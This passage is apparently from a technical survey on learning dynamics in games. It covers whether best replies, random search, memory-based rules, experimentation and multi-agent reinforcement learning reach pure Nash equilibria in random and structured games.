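When α is above 0.68 there are many traps, but play still almost always reaches an equilibrium first if there are enough players. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) proves this for every α between 0 and 1. Equilibria far outnumber traps. At α = 0.8, for example, the number of equilibria grows as 1.8ⁿ and the number of four-profile traps only as about 1.31ⁿ. Play could still meet a trap first if the traps lay in regions with no equilibria, so much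 of the proof concerns the positions of traps and equilibria. It shows that they form small clusters, and that play is likely to come across many clusters containing only equilibria.

The theorem also covers a player who switches actions at random without looking at the payoffs, as long as play stops on reaching an equilibrium. So it holds mainly because of where the equilibria and traps are, and much less because best replies tend to lead to equilibria. Best replies do seem to be faster. In simulations with 15 players, they typically took fewer steps to reach an equilibrium than switching at random.

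### Nearly all games with an equilibrium are connected

The result of Amiet and colleagues concerns play from one given starting profile. A game could still contain a few profiles from which play never reaches an equilibrium, and a weakly acyclic game has none. Johnston and colleagues cover every starting profile and also allow more than two actions. They ask what share of the games with a pure equilibrium and no ties is connected, meaning that best-reply paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every equilibrium. Every connected game is weakly acyclic.

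**Theorem.** There are positive constants c and δ such that, if no player has more than δ√(n/log n) actions, the share of these games that are connected is at least 1 − e^(−cn).

The share that is not connected therefore shrinks exponentially as players are added, if players greatly outnumber actions. The theorem does not give useful values for c and δ, so we cannot use it to work out how many players are enough. To estimate this, Johnston and colleagues drew 10,000 games with an equilibrium for each of several combinations of the number of players and the number of actions. The connected share was close to 1 even for fairly small games.

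The proof starts from the typical profile. With n players and k actions each, about n/k players are at a best reply, so many arrows lead into and out of the profile. Johnston and colleagues call such profiles good, and show that nearly all profiles are good and that best-reply paths connect all the good ones. Among the remaining profiles, any that is not an equilibrium has an arrow out, and its paths almost always lead to a good profile. An equilibrium has arrows coming in from every player's other actions, so some good profile almost always leads to it.

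Acyclic games, in contrast, are extremely rare. Suppose ten players have two actions each and are split into five pairs. If everyone outside a pair keeps their actions fixed, the pair plays a two-player game, which has a best-reply cycle with probability 1/8. The other eight players can act in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the five pairs give 1,280 small games. These games share no payoff comparisons, so their cycles occur independently. The chance that none has a cycle is (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁵. In general, Johnston and colleagues show that among games with an equilibrium, the share that are acyclic is at most e^(−cn·2ⁿ) for some positive constant c.

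Together, these results explain the large difference between the two orders of play. Nearly every large random game with an equilibrium has cycles where play in a fixed rotation can get stuck, but play can escape them if the players are drawn independently.

Connectedness also simplifies the counting of mistakes described in the section on Young. In a connected game, once mistakes have moved play to a profile that is not an equilibrium, best replies alone can take it to any equilibrium, so only the mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium count. Someone who controls the order of moves could also steer play from any such profile to whichever equilibrium they prefer, at least when best replies are unique.

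Results for two actions do not always hold for more. Johnston and colleagues also find that in nearly all large games that have an equilibrium and two or three actions per player, play can get from every profile that is not an equilibrium to every profile with at least one arrow into it, but that this holds in almost none with four or more actions. The difference comes from profiles that play can enter only from a few others, which have no arrows into them. With k actions per player, the average number of these profiles is n·((k − 1)ᵏ/kᵏ⁻¹)ⁿ⁻¹. The expression in the outer brackets is 1/2 for two actions and 8/9 for three, but it is 81/64 for four, so with four actions the average number grows with n.

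### Few players with many actions

The theorem on connected games does not cover games with few players and many actions per player. In their companion paper on many-action games, revised in June 2026, Johnston and colleagues show that the share of these games that are not connected does not shrink to zero as the number of actions grows. Among games with an equilibrium, this share tends to 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four. It tends to zero as the number of players grows, whatever the number of actions.

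Working backwards from an equilibrium in a three-player game with k actions each shows where the 1.3% comes from. Each player has k − 1 other actions from which a best reply leads to the equilibrium. In each of the resulting profiles, each of the other two players is already playing a best reply with probability 1/k, and if so, that player's k − 1 other actions give a further group of profiles that lead to it. So each group of k − 1 profiles leads back to about two further groups on average, then four, and so on.

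Although the average doubles at every step, the chain may die out by chance. The probability of this is the smallest solution of x = e^(2(x−1)), about 0.203. An equilibrium has three such chains, one for each player, and all three die out with probability 0.203³, or about 0.8%. When they do, only a tiny part of the game leads to that equilibrium.

A game with a hard-to-reach equilibrium may also have one that is easy to reach, and then the game is weakly acyclic but not connected. Independent draws usually fail only if every equilibrium is hard to reach. Johnston and colleagues prove that the numbers of easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach equilibria are approximately independent Poisson variables, with means of about 0.992 and 0.008. We can calculate from this that, among games with an equilibrium, the share with only hard-to-reach equilibria tends to about 0.5%.

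Heinrich and colleagues conjectured that with more than two players, the success rate among games with an equilibrium tends to 1 as q grows, even if only the number of actions increases. This is slightly wrong for three players, where the rate tends to 99.5%, a difference that would be hard to see in simulations.

With two players, each chain leads back to only one further group on average and eventually dies out. The connected share, and even the weakly acyclic share, tends to zero as the number of actions grows. Under better replies, by contrast, nearly all large two-player games with an equilibrium are weakly acyclic, according to a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that Johnston and colleagues cite.

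### Between a rotation and a random order

Heinrich and colleagues also simulated orders that lie between a fixed rotation and independent draws. They listed each player once, added entries for randomly drawn players, shuffled the list and repeated that order indefinitely. With no added entries, this is a fixed rotation, and it becomes closer to independent draws as the list grows.

In the running example, started from (0,0,0), half of all rotations reach the equilibrium. If one player gets a second turn, the list has four turns, and 20 of the 36 equally likely combinations of repeated player and order (56%) reach it. The order 1-1-3-2 succeeds because player 3 moves before player 2 once player 1 has moved, while 1-1-2-3 cycles forever. A longer list has more chances to contain the turns that lead out of a cycle.

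In simulations with three players and two or three actions each, longer lists reached an equilibrium more often but took more turns on average when they did. Heinrich and colleagues describe this as an apparent trade-off between success and speed.

Part of the difference in speed may come from averaging over different games. A rotation can succeed only if play reaches an equilibrium before it starts to repeat, so its successes are fairly quick. A longer list also succeeds in some games where play first goes round a cycle several times, which raises its average. In the running example, rotations that succeed from (0,0,0) take three to five turns, while independent draws always succeed but take 18 turns on average. A fairer test of speed would compare the orders only on games where all of them succeed.

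Potential games provide such a test, since every order that keeps giving everyone a turn reaches an equilibrium. According to Heinrich and colleagues, Durand and Gaujal found in 2016 that a fixed rotation is faster on average than any other order in randomly drawn potential games. A rotation gives every other player a turn before anyone moves again, while independent draws often pick someone who has just moved and has nothing to gain. A rotation can still do badly in a particular game, such as Mirrokni's line of players.

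### How long random play takes in large games

Play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1, but this guarantee gives no practical limit on how long that takes, and the general bound L·n^L is usually far too high to be useful. Johnston and colleagues leave out convergence times because they depend on the process and the game, but they expect best replies with inertia to take exponentially long in large games.

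A rough calculation for independently drawn payoffs supports the same conclusion. Suppose n players have two actions each and there are no ties. When a move leads to a new profile, the mover is playing a best reply, and each other player is also doing so with probability ½. The new profile is therefore an equilibrium with probability about 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so play must pass through roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹ profiles to reach one.

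| Players | Rounds before a rotation repeats, roughly √q | Moves before random play succeeds, roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 512 |
| 20 | 724 | 524,288 |
| 30 | 23,170 | 537 million |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest why random and fixed orders differ so much. Under a fixed rotation, play visits a small part of the game and then repeats itself. Independent draws keep moving play to new profiles until it reaches an equilibrium, and in a large random game this is close to an exhaustive search. If 30 people each revised their action once a day, half a billion moves would take tens of thousands of years.

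Ties shorten the search by making equilibria more common. With 15 players, equilibria make up about one in 75 profiles at α = 0.5 and nearly half at α = 0.9. Collevecchio and colleagues ran 500 trials at each of five values of α in this range. Among trials that did not hit a trap, the median number of steps fell as α rose. They say their work on the time to equilibrium is ongoing.

In their 2016 article on the speed of evolution, Arieli and Young study weakly acyclic games in which each role has a large population. They find that when people switch to better replies at random, the time they take to come close to an equilibrium depends on whether their random delays and choices are independent of each other.

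If players revise independently, the time to reach an equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even in games with very simple payoffs. In a large group, individual differences average out, so the group moves almost predictably and may keep following a cycle. Leaving the cycle can require an unlikely coincidence among many players. This is also why the two groups of 300 in Penna and Viennot's example keep exchanging majorities.

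Play can converge much faster if shared events affect many people at once. Arieli and Young show that with enough such correlation, the time to converge stays below a fixed limit however large the population becomes. Suppose play can leave a cycle only if all 100 members of one group delay their moves while another group switches. If each member delays independently with probability ½, the chance that they all delay is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻³⁰. If a shared interruption delays the whole group with probability ½, the chance is ½ for a group of any size.

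### What random payoffs leave out

Random games have almost no structure. With ten players and two actions each, a player's payoffs are 1,024 unrelated numbers. If any one of the other nine players switches actions, the player's best reply changes with probability ½, whatever the actions represent. In most applications, though, payoffs follow a pattern. A driver cares how many others use the same road but not who they are, and a network operator's payoffs depend mainly on what its neighbours do.

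These patterns can change the results. A fixed rotation always reaches an equilibrium in a potential game, but a randomly drawn game is almost never a potential game. Milchtaich's congestion games always have an equilibrium, while over a third of large random games have none. The theorem of Johnston and colleagues extends to any class that makes up at least a fixed share of the games with an equilibrium, such as those with exactly three equilibria, which are about 6% of all large games. Potential games make up a vanishing share, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using similar methods to study games on networks and games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters.

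The number of equilibria depends on how different players' payoffs at the same profile are correlated, according to a result by Rinott and Scarsini that Amiet and colleagues describe. If the correlation is positive, so that players tend to like the same profiles, the number of equilibria grows without limit as the game gets larger. If it is negative, the chance of having any equilibrium tends to zero. The figure of 63% applies only when one player's payoff at a profile is independent of another's.

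## What can be guaranteed when best replies are not enough?

Large random games with many players hardly ever have traps that stop play from reaching an equilibrium, but a game with more structure may have such a trap. Players who only use best replies may then never reach an equilibrium, even though one exists. Players may still reach one if they remember more than the last profile, or if they sometimes try actions that are not best replies.

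### A trap beside an equilibrium

A game that is not weakly acyclic has at least one trap of more than one profile, which best replies can enter but not leave (see the first section).

*Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with four players who each choose 1 or 2. A player gets a payoff of 1 for a best reply and 0 otherwise.

- Players 3 and 4 want to match each other.
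- Player 1 wants to match player 2.
- Player 2 wants to match player 1, unless players 3 and 4 both choose 1. In that case player 2 wants to differ from player 1.

The game has two equilibria, (1,1,2,2) and (2,2,2,2), both strict. But if play starts at (1,1,1,1), player 2 switches to 2, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to 1, and player 1 follows again, which restores (1,1,1,1). Players 3 and 4 match throughout, so they have no reason to move.

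Best-reply dynamics cannot leave these four profiles. At each profile, only one player can gain by switching, so no order of play can break the cycle, and inertia only slows it down. To get out, players 3 and 4 would both have to switch to 2, but the first to do so would get 0 instead of 1.

Outside the trap, the order matters. If players 3 and 4 start with different actions, whichever moves first decides the outcome. If player 3 copies a 2, play reaches an equilibrium, and if player 4 copies a 1, play enters the trap. Under independent draws the two players are equally likely to move first, so play from a randomly chosen profile reaches an equilibrium half the time.

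### Rules that use only the last profile

A cleverer rule than best replies might avoid such traps. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies what players can achieve if each sees everyone's actions but knows only their own payoffs. A rule is "uncoupled" if it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. All players choose at once in every period and may randomise, and their rules do not change over time.

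Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if the rules use only the last profile, they cannot reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. The four-player game shows why.

At (1,1,1,1) player 3 is at a best reply. Suppose that in a second game player 3 has the same payoffs, but each of the others gets 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 2, whatever anyone else does. In that game (1,1,1,1) is the only equilibrium, so a rule that always succeeds must keep player 3 at 1 there. Player 3's rule depends only on player 3's payoffs and the last profile, which are the same in both games. So player 3 must also stay at 1 in the original game, and by the same argument so must player 4. The same holds at the other three profiles of the trap, so play never leaves it.

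If payoffs can tie, three players with two actions each are enough for a counterexample. In another game from Jaggard and colleagues, player 3 always gets 1 from action 2, and gets 1 from action 1 only if both of the others choose 1. Players 1 and 2 both want to choose 1 if player 3 does, but they play matching pennies if player 3 chooses 2. The only equilibrium is (1,1,1). If player 3 starts at 2, player 3 never leaves it because it is always a best reply, and the other two cycle forever.

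One rule does as well as any that uses only the last profile. A player at a best reply stays, and any other player picks uniformly at random from all their actions, including the current one. We can call this the stay-or-search rule. If any uncoupled last-profile rule succeeds in all games of a given size, or in all those with unique best replies, then so does this one. Jaggard and colleagues use this fact to complete the classification that Hart and Mas-Colell began. "Yes" means that stay-or-search reaches a pure equilibrium in every game of that size that has one:

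| Size of game | All games | Games with unique best replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, at least one with two actions | Yes | Yes |
| Two players, three or more actions each | No | Yes |
| Three players, at least one with two actions | No | Yes |
| Three players, three or more actions each | No | No |
| Four or more players | No | No |

So with three or more players, no last-profile rule works in every game, however few actions they have.

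In the three-by-three game of Yongacoglu and colleagues, best replies cycle without reaching the equilibrium (T, L), but random search lets the players escape. At (M, C), only the column player wants to move. The best reply is R, but the column player may also try L, which gives a lower payoff. Neither player is then playing a best reply, so both search at random. They reach (T, L) in the next period with probability 1/9, and otherwise can try again later. Solving the equations for the nine profiles gives an average wait of 24 periods to reach (T, L) from any profile in the cycle.

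### Remembering two periods

The impossibility result depends on players having to stay put whenever they are at a best reply, since the current profile might be an equilibrium. No player can check this alone, because each knows only their own payoffs. With a memory of two periods, they can use repetition as a signal. Hart and Mas-Colell give each player the following rule:

- If the last two profiles were identical and your action is a best reply, play it again.
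- Otherwise, choose uniformly at random from all your actions.

**Theorem.** Under this rule, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every finite game that has one.

Once the players have played an equilibrium twice in a row, everyone repeats it for ever. If the last two profiles differ, everyone randomises, so they have a positive chance of playing an equilibrium in each of the next two periods and settling on it. If the players have repeated a profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one of them is not playing a best reply and may break the repetition, after which everyone randomises again. Play therefore has a positive chance of settling within three periods from any history, and the block argument from the section on random draws shows that it settles on an equilibrium with probability one.

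In the four-player game, players 3 and 4 no longer stay at 1 just because they match. As soon as player 1 or 2 changes action, the last two profiles differ, and players 3 and 4 randomise too. According to Hart and Mas-Colell, Aniol Llorente showed that one of the players needs a memory of only one period.

The method is close to blind search. In a game with N profiles and one equilibrium, the players must land on the equilibrium twice in a row by chance, which takes roughly N² periods. In the three-by-three game, players starting from the cycle take about 97 periods on average, four times as long as with stay-or-search. Ten players with two actions each would need about a million periods.

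Players who do not randomise can search faster if they agree beforehand on a list of all the profiles. Jaggard and colleagues give a rule for players who remember the last three periods. The players propose a profile by playing it twice, and then anyone who is not at a best reply switches to one. If nobody switches, the profile is an equilibrium and they keep playing it. Otherwise, they all move on to the next profile on the list. Each profile takes about three periods, so ten players with two actions each, who have 1,024 profiles, need at most about 3,000 periods. Two periods of memory are enough if every player has at least four actions, but one period is never enough without randomness.

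Both methods require players to choose actions they have no immediate reason to choose. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even banning the currently worst action can prevent convergence. In the four-player game, each player has two actions, so avoiding the worst one means always playing the best reply, and play stays in the trap.

### Letting dissatisfied players try anything

Yongacoglu and colleagues ask in which games the stay-or-search rule works. They define a satisficing path as a sequence of profiles in which every player at a best reply keeps the same action in the next period. The others may stay or switch to any action, and several may switch at once. A game is "generalized weakly acyclic" if every profile has a satisficing path to a pure equilibrium.

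**Theorem.** Stay-or-search reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every profile if and only if the game is generalized weakly acyclic.

Every weakly acyclic game belongs to this class, because a best-reply path is also a satisficing path. The three-by-three game belongs to it too, but the four-player game does not. The freedom to try anything helps only players with at least three actions. If a player has two actions and is not at a best reply, the other action is the best reply. In the three-player running example, stay-or-search is therefore the same as best replies with inertia of ½.

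The wider class can be easier to recognise. A two-player game belongs to it if it has a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one player, say player 1. If player 2 is not playing a best reply, player 2 can switch to their equilibrium action, and player 1's only best reply is then their own equilibrium action. If only player 1 is not playing a best reply, player 1 can switch to an action against which player 2's current action is not a best reply, which leads back to the first case. If there is no such action, player 2's current action is a best reply to anything player 1 does, so player 1 reaches an equilibrium by playing a best reply.

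Symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and only the actions matter, not who takes them, also belong to the class if they have a pure equilibrium. Two players who choose the same action are either both satisfied, meaning that they are at a best reply, or both dissatisfied. Starting with one dissatisfied player, we can build a group who all choose the same action. If the group is dissatisfied, its members switch together to the action of someone outside it, who then joins the group. If the group is satisfied, a dissatisfied outsider joins by copying its action. This continues until play reaches an equilibrium or the group includes everyone. If the group includes everyone and they are dissatisfied, they can all move to an equilibrium together.

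With more players and no symmetry, a strict equilibrium is not enough, as the four-player game shows. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that it is enough if, whenever some but not all players are fixed at their parts of the equilibrium, the game among the rest has only one pure equilibrium. Then, as long as play has not reached an equilibrium, someone who is not yet playing their part is dissatisfied and can switch to it. The four-player game fails this condition because fixing players 1 and 2 at 2 leaves players 3 and 4 with two ways to match.

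With this freedom, players no longer improve at each step. At (M, C), the column player has to move from a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0 before play can reach (T, L), and cannot know that this will be worthwhile. Search is also slow when there are many actions. A player with 100 actions and one best reply needs 100 tries on average to find it, even if nobody else moves, whereas a player who can compute the best reply needs one.

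Players who can randomise have more satisficing paths. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) allow each player to choose any mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. They prove that every finite game then has a satisficing path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium, with at most as many steps as there are players. The equilibrium may be mixed, so the result also covers games like matching pennies.

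Their proof increases the number of dissatisfied players. At each step, the dissatisfied players look for a change that keeps them all dissatisfied and makes at least one other player dissatisfied. If this continues until nobody is satisfied, they can all jump to an equilibrium. If it stops earlier, the dissatisfied players move to an equilibrium among themselves while the others stay put. The others remain satisfied because they are satisfied at nearby profiles where the first group is still dissatisfied, and small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in payoffs.

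In the four-player game at (1,1,1,1), player 2 can switch to choosing 1 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¾. Player 2 would still do better by choosing 2 for certain, and now player 1 would also prefer 2. Their choices don't affect players 3 and 4, so the list of players who want to change strategy cannot grow further. Players 1 and 2 then each switch to choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a mixed equilibrium after two steps but brings play no closer to a pure equilibrium.

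The theorem proves that such a path exists but doesn't give players a way to find it. Yongacoglu and colleagues choose each step with full knowledge of the game, and the last step may require computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. Random search doesn't solve this problem, because a random choice from a continuum of mixed strategies has no chance of exactly matching one particular strategy.

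### Players who see only their own payoffs

So far players have known whether they were at a best reply. A driver who does not know how long other routes would have taken cannot work this out. Marden and colleagues study players who see only their own actions and the payoffs that they receive. In "simple experimentation", each player keeps a baseline action and a baseline payoff, and follows these steps:

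1. In the first period, choose an action at random. That action and its payoff become the first baselines.
2. In each later period, play the baseline action with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, pick any action at random.
3. If you tried a different action and it paid more than the baseline payoff, make both the action and its payoff your new baselines.
4. If you tried a different action and it did not pay more, keep the old baselines.
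5. If you played the baseline action, keep it, but replace the baseline payoff with what you just received.

**Theorem.** Take any finite game that is weakly acyclic under better replies, and any probability p below 1. If ε is small enough, then at every sufficiently late time the players are at a pure equilibrium with probability at least p.

The guarantee also covers all games that are weakly acyclic in the narrower, best-reply sense. But it promises only a high probability of being at an equilibrium at any one time, because the players never stop experimenting and will occasionally leave one. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that this is the best possible guarantee when players see only their own payoffs, since a player who never experiments at an equilibrium could not find out that it is one.

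The rule works because play reaches an equilibrium much more easily than it leaves one. Each step on a better-reply path requires only one player to experiment, whereas leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments, at the same time or in quick succession.

The stag hunt from the section on Young illustrates this. Suppose both players have Stag as their baseline action and get 4 each. If player 1 tries Hare, player 1 gets 3 and goes back to Stag, while player 2 gets 0, which becomes player 2's baseline payoff. Usually nobody experiments in the next period, and player 2's baseline payoff returns to 4. But if player 2 tries Hare in that period, player 2 gets 3, which is more than the baseline payoff of 0, and so adopts Hare.

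With ε = 0.01, such a coincidence takes about 20,000 periods on average. Once one player has Stag as a baseline and the other has Hare, it takes only about 100 periods to reach an equilibrium, because a single experiment by either player can bring them there. A calculation for this game shows that the players spend about half their time at each equilibrium when ε is small. In Young's adaptive play with rare mistakes, they spend nearly all their time at Hare.

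In large groups ε has to be very small, because even one experiment takes play away from the equilibrium for a period. With 100 players and ε = 0.01, the chance that none of them chooses at random in a given period is only 37%. Raising it to 95% requires an ε of about 0.0005, which slows the search for an equilibrium correspondingly.

A single payoff is a poor measure of an action if it also varies by chance. Marden and colleagues therefore describe a second rule, in which players mostly keep their baseline actions for a long phase but occasionally try others. At the end of the phase, they compare the average payoff of each action with that of the baseline. They then switch to one of the actions that did clearly better or, with some probability, keep the baseline. From one phase to the next, the rule is close to better replies with inertia, and it gives the same kind of guarantee.

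More recent work uses reinforcement, in which an action becomes more likely each time it brings a reward. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) also scales this effect by how satisfied the player is. The paper describes its method as the first reinforcement method to address convergence in weakly acyclic games with noisy payoffs. A companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), uses the better-reply definition and considers only games whose payoffs are all positive.

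### Learning algorithms

Programs that learn by trial and error face the same difficulty when several learn at once, because each one's payoffs change whenever the others change their behaviour. Yongacoglu and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In their version, every learner keeps its policy fixed for a long phase, apart from occasional experiments, so the others can learn in a stable environment. After the phase, a learner keeps its policy if it looks close to a best reply, and otherwise sometimes replaces it with a random one.

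The policies thus change roughly as they would under stay-or-search. If the game between policies is generalized weakly acyclic, and phases are long enough and experiments rare enough, the learners play an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired in all sufficiently late phases. If the phases grow fast enough, the learners settle at an equilibrium with probability 1. In a simulation, two learners with nine policies each played a game in which better replies could cycle forever. They reached equilibrium more consistently in later phases, but the run took 300 phases of 30,000 periods to search 81 combinations of policies.

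Many common methods come with no such guarantee. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several of the methods it tests lack one, including Q-learning run independently by each program. It bases its own convergence theorem on Nash-Q, in which learners repeatedly compute an equilibrium from everyone's estimated payoffs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an experiment by Hu and Wellman in which Nash-Q converged in every trial of a simple grid game, while independent Q-learning converged in 20%. However, Nash-Q is not uncoupled, because each learner has to see the others' rewards. Each learner's table of values also grows exponentially with the number of players.

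*Agentic Markets* (2025) proves, with an extended version of matching pennies, that even when a game has a unique strict equilibrium, learners who gradually adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their payoffs may fail to reach it from some starting points. Stay-or-search would reach such an equilibrium with probability 1 in any finite two-player game, because dissatisfied players can switch to actions that currently give them lower payoffs.
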